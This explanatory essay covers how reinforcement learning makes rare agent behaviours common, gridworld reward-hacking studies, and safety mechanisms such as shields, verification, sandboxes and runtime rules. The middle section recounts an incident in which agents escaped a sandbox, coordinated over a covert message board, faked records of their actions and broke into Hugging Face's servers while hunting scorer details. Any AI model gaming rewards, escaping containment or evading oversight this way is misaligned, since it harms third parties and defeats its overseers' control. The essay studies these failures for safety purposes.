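| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. When all eight attempts fail, their rewards all equal the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task.

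Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. If a successful agent also looked through folders it didn't need, the update makes that more likely too. Over many groups, a useless habit should appear as often in failures as in successes, so the updates for and against it roughly cancel. But if looking around helps the agent succeed even occasionally, the updates don't cancel, and the habit becomes more likely overall.

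### From one in 10,000 to common

Suppose that on each attempt the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of overwriting the tests instead of repairing the program. A developer who watches 1,000 attempts before training has about a 90% chance of never seeing this happen. In a training run of 100,000 attempts, the agent would overwrite the tests ten times on average even if the probability never rose, and the chance of it never doing so would be about 1 in 22,000.

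The trick's probability rises because the tests pass and the scorer gives a reward of 1. If honest attempts always fail and each update containing the trick doubles its probability, the trick first appears after 10,000 attempts on average, again after 5,000 more, then after another 2,500, and so on. After about 20,000 attempts, the agent uses the trick about half the time. If each update multiplied the probability by only 1.2, this would take about 60,000 attempts. These growth rates are assumptions, and real training mixes many tasks, some of which the trick won't fit. Even so, a developer who checks for a trick early in a run can find nothing, and then find it in a large share of attempts later in the same run.

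How fast a trick spreads also depends on whether other approaches succeed. In a group with three honest passes and one pass by the trick, all four get an advantage of +1.00, so training doesn't favour the trick over honest solutions. On a task that the agent can't solve as intended, only attempts that use the trick get a positive advantage. Impossible tasks in the training set therefore waste computing time and can also reinforce unintended routes, since any reward they yield must come from one.

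Reinforcement learning updates a model based only on actions it has tried, so a model could in principle influence its own training by choosing which actions to explore.

### Entropy and its collapse

Developers often track how much a model still explores during training by logging its policy entropy. At a single token, the entropy is

H = −[sum of p × ln p over all possible next tokens]

where p is the probability of each token. If the model is certain, H is 0. If it gives "door" 95% and "box" 5%, H is 0.199, and if it gives each 50%, H is 0.693. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines policy entropy as the average of H over all the tokens in a response and over responses to a whole set of tasks.

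This average tends to fall steeply during training. In one logged run of a search agent, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a drop from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If every token were a choice between two options, the probability of the less likely one would have fallen from almost 5% to just over 1%. The average falls because of a feedback loop in which training raises the probability of attempts that won, so the next group contains more attempts like them and fewer alternatives. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, which is consistent with this feedback loop.

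Entropy collapse can also stop learning. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model trained with GRPO had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and its test score stopped improving at around the same time. A variant that kept entropy stable continued to improve. GRPO may have stalled because eight nearly identical attempts usually earn identical rewards, which makes every advantage in the update zero.

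Cui and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the relationship is regular enough to write down. As *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports it, their empirical formula is

R = −a × exp(H) + b

where R is the model's performance and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Performance rises as entropy falls and can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. If the formula applied to the search agent, the drop from 0.188 to 0.070 would have used up about 65% of the improvement still available. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found a looser connection, with correlations between entropy and performance that varied greatly from task to task, so entropy was not a reliable stand-in for performance on most benchmarks.

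Policy entropy is even less useful for finding a rare action. If the trick with a probability of 1 in 10,000 depends on one token in a response of 1,000, the entropy at that token is about 0.001. This adds about a millionth to the average, which is too little to notice when the average is 0.070. Even when the agent uses the trick half the time, the token adds only 0.0007, or 1% of the average. Entropy also doesn't depend on which option is the likely one, so an agent that overwrites the tests once in 10,000 attempts has the same entropy at that token as one that overwrites them 9,999 times.

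A developer who sees entropy collapse can conclude that the model has settled into a few ways of working, but someone has to look at the model's attempts to find out whether one of those ways is a trick.

### Whether training only sharpens the base model

If updates act only on what the model has tried, training may only pick out behaviour that the model could already produce. Yue and colleagues argued this in 2025. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues at Apple summarise the argument in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026). They say that, on reasoning problems, reinforcement learning struggles to teach new tasks and instead refines the model's output towards successes it could already achieve. This refinement is often called sharpening.

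Sharpening would be good news for safety because a developer could list most of the tricks that training might make common. To do this, the developer would sample the base model (the model before this training) many times and pick out the attempts that the scorer rewards. But a trick with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 19% chance of appearing in 2,048 samples, so the developer would need about as many attempts as the training run itself. The list also wouldn't show which trick will become most common, since that depends partly on which one happens to turn up first.

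Training in stages could also take the model beyond anything on the list. Suppose a trick needs two unusual steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The base model takes both steps in 1 in 100 million attempts. But if the first step earns some reward by itself, training makes it common, and the second then appears after about 10,000 more attempts. Every update reinforces something the model already does, but no realistic sample of the base model would have contained the full trick.

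Szot and colleagues tried to overcome the base model's limits directly. Their method aims to vary what the agent does, not just its wording. The model first writes a short strategy in plain language at a high temperature, then chooses its actions at a lower one. Some later attempts start from a strategy that worked, and others from one that failed, which the model is told to criticise and replace with a better one.

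In a coding environment, the base model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 tries. Strategy-Guided Exploration reached a success rate of 73%, so at least 4% of the problems must be ones that it solved and the base model failed on every try. The best of the other reinforcement-learning methods reached 64%, which is within what the base model could already do.

That doesn't show that the base model could never solve them. If it solved a problem once in 10,000 tries on average, it would still fail 2,048 times in a row 81% of the time. The model being trained also wrote the strategies itself, so it may already have had at least some of the ability but needed a different prompt to show it. The result is stronger evidence against the forecast than against the sharpening view. A developer who samples the base model with its ordinary prompt will miss behaviour that it reaches when it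 plans, reads about earlier failures and tries again. Agents increasingly do all of these in normal use.

### Safety gridworlds with language models

Training can also miss a good route because the model is competent from the start. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports this in the small test worlds of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Çağatan and Zhao presented the worlds as text and gave the model only the grid, its own identity and the available moves. The agent receives an observed reward, while a score hidden from it measures what the designers wanted. The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of the worlds.

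In one world, Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes it. A safe agent takes the longer path whether or not the supervisor is there. In the two smallest models, training raised the observed reward sharply while the hidden score stayed near zero. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter run reached about 40 and 25, but the researchers had to stop it before it had fully settled. The larger models did better on both measures, but a gap of about 15 points remained. Before training, all four models had scored close to the minimum and showed no such gap, so training produced it.

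In Boat Race, the agent is meant to go round a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models instead moved back and forth over a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to the models' initial competence. Older reinforcement-learning agents started with random moves, so they sometimes found the longer, safe path by chance. A language model can already interpret the grid, so it heads for the nearest reward in nearly every attempt. GRPO compares attempts only with others in the same group, so if none of them took the safe path, the update cannot favour it.

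The researchers tried several remedies. A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored regions and question the obvious move increased exploration at first, but the model settled on the shortcut once it had found it. Showing it ten past steps instead of two didn't help, and neither did an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps. A small entropy bonus had no effect on the shortcuts, and one ten times larger made the model write nonsense. An entropy bonus rewards variety in the choice of tokens, but the agent needed to commit to a different route and follow it for many steps.

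Poor exploration is only part of the explanation, because in two of these worlds the observed reward gives an agent little reason to prefer the safe route even after finding it. In one, the shortcut earns more observed reward when no supervisor is present. In the other, Boat Race, the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without further training and had a hidden score of 48.4, but its observed reward was 24.1, only slightly more than the 22 that the trained models got from going back and forth. Better exploration can correct a reward hack only where the intended behaviour earns more training reward than the hack.

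Island Navigation is a cleaner example because the observed reward and the safety score are the same. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. The smaller models mistook water for the goal, probably because entering either ends the episode. The agent loses a point for each step, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering, and GRPO reinforced it. Walking to the goal would have scored far more, but the models rarely or never tried it. One run at 14 billion parameters found the goal and came close to the maximum score, but other runs of the same size didn't.

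### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the gridworlds, finding an easy reward ended the search early. An agent that can't find any reward may keep searching until it gives up or runs out of time. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, some of the agents broke out of their sandbox, the computing environment meant to contain their actions. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a longer OpenAI technical report, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with the safety group Redwood Research.

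The behaviour began in training, two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent on 8 May had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it wasn't permitted to go online. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to get the files. It tried unsuccessfully to get online through a service for installing software, and happened to leave a file there. On 12 May, another agent with a missing file used the same service to leave a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found notes like this and replied, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents were using it to share ways of getting onto the internet.

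An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the internet access in late May. An alert on 27 June led investigators to the board again, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response hadn't understood what the message board meant.

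The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which the agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret code, called a flag. Some tasks have no solution, because the flaw can't be used that way. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible worked out how to leave messages on the rebuilt service and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

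Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days trying to fool that check. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked, and about 700 agents took part between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and took some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

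Much of this was exploration in the strict sense. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task because the others could learn something about the scorer from the result. The message board also made discoveries common behaviour faster than training does, without any change to the network's weights. When one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, it posted the discovery, and within a day the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Researchers would not have predicted this by sampling agents in isolation, since METR judges that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's results alone.

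Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left without joining. Others noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. One agent paused over whether it should run code there, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, because it treated the message as authorisation.

#### The causes OpenAI gives

OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour that contributed: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. To examine reward hacking, it reviewed a training run that had helped to produce the main model involved, a research model never meant for release. During that run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. Some of this behaviour earned reward.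 One agent, asked to recreate a software package, broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high score. OpenAI writes that training reinforced such behaviour and that this "may have contributed" to what happened in July.

The caution is appropriate. Reinforcement should make a rewarded trick more common during a run, but a rising curve doesn't show that the rewarded probing in May and June caused the attack in July. Researchers could test that by training a similar model without those rewards and giving it the same tasks.

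The evidence on persistence is stronger. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) were ones that no OpenAI model had solved. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and the agents that drove the incident used unusually large amounts of reasoning. The company now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

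OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication arose from training in which agents were supposed to work together. This is plausible because the research model's training included collaboration between agents, and the behaviour became more frequent during the training run. The research model was also in training while the first message board existed, so its agents may have learned that looking for one another was useful.

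The models' behaviour also depended on the setting. OpenAI had run the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, and without the monitoring of agents' reasoning that it applied to many of its training runs. In a later experiment, it found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the public ChatGPT product's software and instructions. The same weights can therefore produce very different amounts of dangerous exploration, so a rate measured in one setting may be badly wrong for another.

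#### What METR and Redwood could check

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and from this estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the board's activity between 7 and 13 July.

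Nobody could read that much in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis and checked what they could. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR reports that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and can't rule out that it sometimes misled the investigators. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had faked the record of some of their own actions, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

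The investigators also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, so they couldn't test how it would behave with solvable tasks or different instructions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR states that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. METR's findings therefore support OpenAI's account of what the agents did in July and the role of impossible tasks, but the explanation based on rewards in May and June rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

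## Limits on what an exploring agent can do

A developer who can't list the tricks an agent might discover can still try to limit the damage. Reinforcement-learning researchers have developed several ways to do this, mostly for robots and small simulated worlds. Each comes with a mathematical guarantee that depends on knowing something in advance, such as what counts as harm, how the environment behaves, or how quickly a safe situation can become dangerous.

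### A budget for violations

The usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, for instance 1 for each safety violation and 0 otherwise, and a budget d. Training then looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

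where E is the average over episodes. The limit applies only to that average. An agent that exactly meets a budget of 0.01 violations per episode will commit about 1,000 of them in 100,000 episodes. The budget also leaves open how the violations are spread. One violation in every hundredth episode gives an average of 0.01, and so does a burst of 100 violations in one episode out of 10,000.

A developer can tighten the budget, but a tighter budget takes more trials to test. To be 95% sure from trials alone that an agent violates a rule less than once in 100,000 episodes, someone has to watch about 300,000 episodes without seeing a violation. A budget of zero would forbid violations altogether, because the number of violations can't be negative and so averages zero only if it is always zero. An agent that starts without knowing which actions violate the rule can't keep to that budget, because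 it learns which ones do by taking them.

Many training programs handle the constraint by putting a price λ on violations and maximising

E[total reward] − λ × (E[total cost] − d)

After each batch of episodes, the program raises λ if the agent is over budget and lowers it if the agent is under. At λ = 5, a violation benefits the agent only if it brings more than 5 units of reward. The program finds the right λ by observing violations, so the agent may exceed its budget until learning has converged. Wang and Zhu tested a method of this kind in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, and its violations kept accumulating during training.

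### Shields

A shield is a program that sits between the agent and its environment and checks each action before it happens. Write φ(s, a) = 1 if a model of the environment marks action a as safe in state s, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

action carried out = a, if φ(s, a) = 1

action carried out = some other action b with φ(s, b) = 1, if φ(s, a) = 0

In the four-action example, an epsilon-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 took the harmful action an average of 12.5 times in 10,000 steps. A shield that detects and blocks that action in that state reduces the number to zero without changing the rest of the agent's exploration.

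Most dangers are harder to recognise, because an action can be harmless in itself and still leave the agent with no safe option a moment later. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition for a robot moving towards an obstacle. The robot has speed v, can brake at a rate of up to B, and picks a new acceleration a every T seconds. An acceleration is safe if

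distance to obstacle − ε > [v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2vT)] ÷ 2B

The right-hand side is the distance the robot covers before its next decision plus the distance it would then need to stop. The margin ε allows for errors in the measured positions. For a robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared and decides every half second, accelerating at 1 metre per second squared requires 2.69 metres of clear space. Holding its speed requires 2 metres, and braking as hard as it can requires 1 metre. If 2.5 metres remain after subtracting the margin, the shield lets the robot hold its speed but not accelerate at that rate.

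Hunt and colleagues built a system called VSRL that applies such conditions to agents whose only input is images. An object detector estimates the positions of objects that matter for safety. Before training starts, theorem-proving software checks that actions meeting the condition can never lead to an unsafe state. During training, the shield tests every action the agent proposes and replaces any that fails with a safe action chosen at random. The researchers compared VSRL with PPO, a standard training algorithm, used on its own. The table gives medians over at least four runs.

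| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting objects on a grid | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal past obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up messes | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The last environment contained a deliberate opportunity for reward hacking. When the agent hit an obstacle, the obstacle disappeared and new messes appeared, which the agent earned reward for cleaning up. The shield prevented the collision and therefore the hack, although the reward function still incentivised it.

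The safety proof behind the zeros assumes that the detector never misplaces an object by more than ε, that the agent starts in a safe state and always has at least one safe action, that the model of the environment includes everything that can happen, and that the model of the agent's controls is correct. Hunt and colleagues consider these assumptions mild for most practical systems. They are easy to meet in simulated worlds with a few simple shapes, where the detector could learn from one picture of each object pasted onto a background. On a real street, a detector that overlooks one pedestrian breaks the first assumption, and the theorem then no longer guarantees safety.

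#### A shield built on a learned model

If nobody has a model of the environment, the agent has to learn one. Wang and Zhu's VELM system fits mathematical formulas to the transitions the agent has recorded and adds an error band wide enough to cover all of them. It then makes a simpler copy of the agent's policy, calculates a region containing every state the copy could reach under the learned model, and adjusts the copy until that whole region is safe. During exploration, VELM allows the agent's own action if all the predicted next states lie in that region, and otherwise substitutes the copy's action.

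The guarantee is a probability. If the real next state falls outside the error band with a probability of less than δ at each step, the agent is still safe after t steps with a probability of at least

(1 − δ)^t

With δ at 0.001, this minimum is 82% for 200 steps but only 37% for 1,000. VELM did much better than that in practice. Over ten control problems, it had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier shield based on a neural network's model of the environment. It also overrode the agent less often in most of them. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, VELM overrode 12% of the agent's actions, while SPICE overrode 81%.

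VELM estimates the error band from past data, so its value of δ is an assumption in situations the agent hasn't met. It also runs the first policy without a shield, because there is no data yet from which to build one. A few early falls do little harm when the agent is balancing a simulated pole, but the missing shield matters more if one mistake can't be undone.

### Growing a safe region

A more cautious way to start from ignorance is to begin with one setting that people know to be safe and move outward in small steps. The method, which Berkenkamp's thesis develops for robots, uses a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives an estimate μ(x) of how safe a setting x is and a standard deviation σ(x) for that estimate. The standard deviation is small near settings the robot has measured and grows further away. The agent works with a pessimistic figure,

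lower bound at x = μ(x) − β × σ(x)

where the multiplier β sets the degree of caution. If safety can change by at most L per unit of distance, another setting x′ also counts as safe when

lower bound at x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ threshold

Suppose the estimate at one setting is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.1, β is 2 and the threshold is 0.2. The lower bound is 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is 0.1 above the threshold. If L is 1, the agent can also certify every setting within a distance of 0.1. It then measures at the edge of this region. If the lower bound there is 0.35, the region can grow by another 0.15 in that direction.

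The safety guarantee depends mostly on the assumption about L. If safety can actually change by 3 per unit of distance, a certified setting 0.1 away might have a safety value of 0, far below the threshold. The guarantee also depends on the multiplier β. When β is 2, a bound at a single point is wrong about 2.3% of the time even if the statistical model is right, and the chance that at least one of 100 independent bounds is wrong is 90%. Proofs that cover the whole region therefore use larger multipliers, which make the region grow more slowly.

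The method also becomes impractical when there are many things to vary. If each measurement covers a distance of 0.1 on either side, five well-placed measurements can certify a dial with a range of length 1. A machine with ten such dials would need at least 5^10 measurements, or nearly 10 million.

### Why language-model agents are harder

A language-model agent has far more possible states and actions than a system with ten dials. Its state includes the text it has read and written, the files on its computer and the contents of the websites it can reach. Its actions include any program it can write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power 5,000 possible texts that are 1,000 tokens long.

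Similarity to known safe commands also doesn't help an agent judge whether a new command is safe. One command can clear a temporary folder while another that differs by one character erases a disk, so there is no useful limit on how fast safety changes between similar commands. A safe region around known commands would contain almost no other commands.

A shield needs a definition of harm, even though it doesn't need distances. The condition for the moving robot takes one line because a collision can be defined by positions. "Don't interfere with other people's systems" has no such formula. Downloading a file from a company's server may be an ordinary part of a task or a break-in, depending on who gave permission and how the agent got there.

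#### How large a network can be and still be verified

One might hope to avoid modelling the world by proving something about the network itself. Neural network verification attempts this. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a property ψ, the verifier tries to prove that

ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X

Testing checks only the inputs someone tries, while a proof shows that a property ψ holds for every input in a set X, including any of those inputs the agent might encounter while exploring. For an image classifier, X might contain every picture that can be made by changing each pixel of a given cat photograph slightly or not at all, and ψ might be that the classifier still answers "cat".

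The fastest verifiers calculate a range for each number inside the network, layer by layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates how this loses precision, using two inputs x and y that each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x + y and x − y, and the next adds the results. The output is 2x, which lies between −2 and 2. But a verifier that keeps only the ranges has −2 to 2 for both intermediate numbers, so it calculates a range of −4 to 4 for their sum. This range is correct but twice as wide as it should be, and the excess builds up in deeper networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used such ranges for part of a calculation, the final bounds loosened by about 2.5 in one small network and by about 750 in a deeper one, where they were too loose to prove anything useful.

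A verifier can recover precision by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the verifier can't tell which a unit will do, it can treat each possibility separately. Fifty undecided units give about a million billion combinations. Good verifiers eliminate many of them at once, but the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Verification also needs memory for large tables in addition to the network's weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the weights over two graphics processors and completed a proof for an image classifier from a benchmark whose largest network has 3.8 million parameters.

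The field's annual competition shows what size of network researchers consider worth trying to verify. The largest network in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same network as the largest the year before. The organisers choose the networks as test problems, and tools can fail on them. The easiest problems for the large classifier allow only one pixel to change. Some other networks in the competition have over 60 million parameters but only two or five inputs, so the verifier has a much smaller space to cover.

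Transformers are even harder to verify. The competition's standard transformer benchmark uses two image classifiers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and Kaulen and colleagues explain that its designers kept them shallow and narrow because verification is difficult. Both classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes techniques for extending proofs to language models on the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 model, but such a proof covers only a limited neighbourhood around one input. Qwen3-235B, the model that completed laps in Boat Race, has about 1,700 times as many parameters as the biggest classifier in the competition and about 3 million times as many as the larger of the two transformers.

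A verifier that could handle a network of any size would still need an exact property to check. "Still a cat" is easy to write down, but an equally exact property for an agent with a web browser would be harder to state. Even with such a property, the proof might not quite match the running system. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round them, so results very close to a boundary can change with the software that runs the network.

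### Guaranteed-safe AI and its critics

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed-safe AI, a research programme to bring proofs of safety to powerful general systems. It has three parts, which VSRL also has on a tiny scale. A world model describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier must produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

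The case for the programme starts from two problems with testing that a proof avoids. Tests can easily miss a rare trick, and an agent may behave differently outside them. A proof also doesn't have to cover the inside of a huge network. The network could propose a plan or write a small control program, and the verifier could check only that output, however the network produced it. Checking a finished proof is also much easier than finding one.

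Writing the models and proofs would take an enormous amount of work, but AI might do much of it. The 2026 verification competition provides some evidence. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, to create a verifier called Vibecheck in two months, and it came second among 13 tools. But verification software is a favourable case, because when two verifiers disagree, a working counterexample shows which one is right. There is no comparable way to find out that a model of the world has left something out.

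That omission is the main concern of critics such as Andrew Dickson. He replied in 2024 that a proof applies to the model and not to the world, and that existing models are much too incomplete. To prove a new molecule harmless, for instance, a verifier would need a model of how human bodies react to it, and biologists don't have one anywhere near good enough.

Supporters can answer that an incomplete model is acceptable as long as it is cautious. VELM's error band, for example, allows for a range of outcomes where the formulas are inexact. But the wider the band, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. If a model of human behaviour is so uncertain that any email might lead to disaster, a shield based on it will block all email. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can build models that are cautious enough to be trusted and precise enough to let the agent do useful work.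 Engineers have built such models for braking cars. The critics' position is more convincing for agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, because such an agent would need a model covering other companies' servers and the messages of a thousand other agents.

### Limits outside the network

Developers of language-model agents can instead control what the network's output can do. The model only produces text, which other software must turn into a command, a payment or a web request. Developers can restrict that software without knowing anything about the weights.

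A sandbox is the simplest restriction. If a computer has no outside connection, every action that needs one has a probability of zero, at any temperature and after any amount of training. Epsilon-greedy and the constrained methods couldn't give such a bound. This bound holds only while the isolation is complete, and agents usually need some outside connection to be useful, such as the software-installation service that OpenAI's agents misused. OpenAI disclosed another breach of network isolation in September 2026.

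Tool permissions let a developer allow some actions and block related ones. An agent might be able to read a database but not change it, or draft an email but not send it. Limiting an agent to one narrow tool rules out whole classes of actions, whereas letting it run code allows any action the code can carry out. Because each permission covers a single tool, permissions may not prevent harm that comes from combining tools. An agent allowed to read customer records and post to a public website can publish the records without exceeding either permission.

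The developer can require a person's approval for steps that are too useful to forbid but too dangerous to leave to the agent, such as deleting data or transferring money. This works well when such steps are rare. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps per task and one step in 50 needs approval. A company running 1,000 tasks a day would have 4,000 requests to review each day, which would take more than 33 hours of work at 30 seconds each. Reviewers under that pressure are likely to approve requests without reading them properly. The developer can reduce the number of requests only by setting rules in advance for which steps don't need approval.

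#### Rules checked at run time

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and what to do if the condition holds. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, ask the user to confirm. Other rules stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or prompt the language model to examine its own plan. The last is a weaker limit than the others because it returns the decision to the network. The checks add only milliseconds to each action.

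The researchers tested the rules on 750 risky programming requests in 25 categories. The agent refused some and produced code for 422. At least one rule fired in 333 of these cases, or 79%. No rule fired in two categories, but the researchers inspected the code and found that the agent hadn't produced the flaw it was asked for. Leaving those two categories out raises the share to 91%, in line with the paper's claim of more than 90%. But the rules caught only 3 of 25 programs in a category about leaking secrets through side channels such as timing. They also flagged 58 programs that the researchers inspected, judged harmless and allowed to run.

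With a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, while the success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto things on a list of what may get wet, so it can't pour water on a laptop, which isn't listed. A list of permitted objects is a good basis for a limit, because an object that nobody thought of is off limits by default.

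These figures are probably higher than a developer should expect in practice, because the researchers wrote the rules from the test set's own descriptions of the risks. They also had OpenAI's o1 write rules after seeing a tenth of the code and household robot cases. On the unseen cases, o1's rules caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the robot's hazards. For driving, o1 saw no examples, and its rules prevented 5 of 8 violations of traffic law.

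The tests also didn't include an agent looking for a way round the rules. AgentSpec's checks on code examine the text of the program, for instance for a command that deletes files. An agent whose first command fails can delete the same files another way, perhaps with a different function or a script it downloads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how data moves through a program would make some of the checks more accurate, but regard the simpler version as a sufficient start. The same rules may give less protection against an agent trained to explore, because it may try more methods. If each method had an independent 10% chance of getting past the rules, an agent that tried ten would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

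### Working out the rules from warnings

Handwritten rules cover only the dangers somebody anticipated. In April 2026, Gallego tested whether a language model could discover the rules itself from nothing more than a warning each time it did something dangerous (*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*).

The tests used versions of five safety gridworlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden score. The model played three episodes, guided by a set of written instructions. It then read the record, which showed the reward and marked the dangerous steps but didn't explain them, rewrote the instructions and played again, for three rounds in all. The model's weights never changed, so everything it learned was in text that a person can read.

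In one world, a box blocks the agent's path. Pushing it into a corner earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of only 35, while moving it safely gives 43 on both. With the warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median hidden score of 43. It worked out that the danger depended on direction, writing that "entering from the north is dangerous". When Gallego withheld the warnings and let the model reflect on the reward alone, the median was 35. In Boat Race, Claude went round the track in the right direction without reflection, with a hidden score of 20, but after three rounds of reflecting on the reward alone, its median fell to −10.

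Claude's median number of warnings in the final round was zero in all five worlds. But there were only three runs per world, and the result for Absent Supervisor is unclear. The paper's text gives a hidden score of 41, the best possible, but its results table gives a median of 25, with runs between 17 and 41. When nobody is watching, an agent that behaves unsafely scores 17.

False alarms lowered the average hidden score over the five worlds by only 15%, even when half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, because the model learned to look for warnings that recurred at the same place. But in Absent Supervisor, the score fell from 41 to 17 once the false-alarm rate reached 20%. Gallego didn't test missed warnings, which are the more serious fault in a safety system. The model has no reason to write a rule about a danger that never triggers a warning.

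The method also depends on something that can already recognise danger. Gallego argues that recognising danger is easier than writing the rules, since a reviewer can often see that an action went wrong without being able to say what the agent should have done. That seems right for many tasks. But the warning comes after the action, so the agent has to do something dangerous at least once before it can learn to avoid it. This is acceptable in a gridworld, where the next episode starts afresh, but an agent working on a company's only copy of a database would need to make its first mistakes in a simulation.

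The finished instructions are part of the model's prompt, so they influence its choices without limiting them. A rule becomes a limit only if someone turns it into a check that runs outside the network. "Avoid cell B" is easy to convert, because a program can block a single move. A rule such as "behave the same whether or not a supervisor is present" is harder, because the program would have to know what the agent would have done in the other situation.

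## Predicting exploratory actions before they happen

If no external limit prevents an action, a developer needs to know how likely the agent is to take it. One kind of forecast estimates how often, over many uses, an agent will take an action that someone has already described, such as sending private files to a stranger. Another estimates the chance that one running agent will take that action in the next few steps. The hardest forecasts are about kinds of action that nobody has described.

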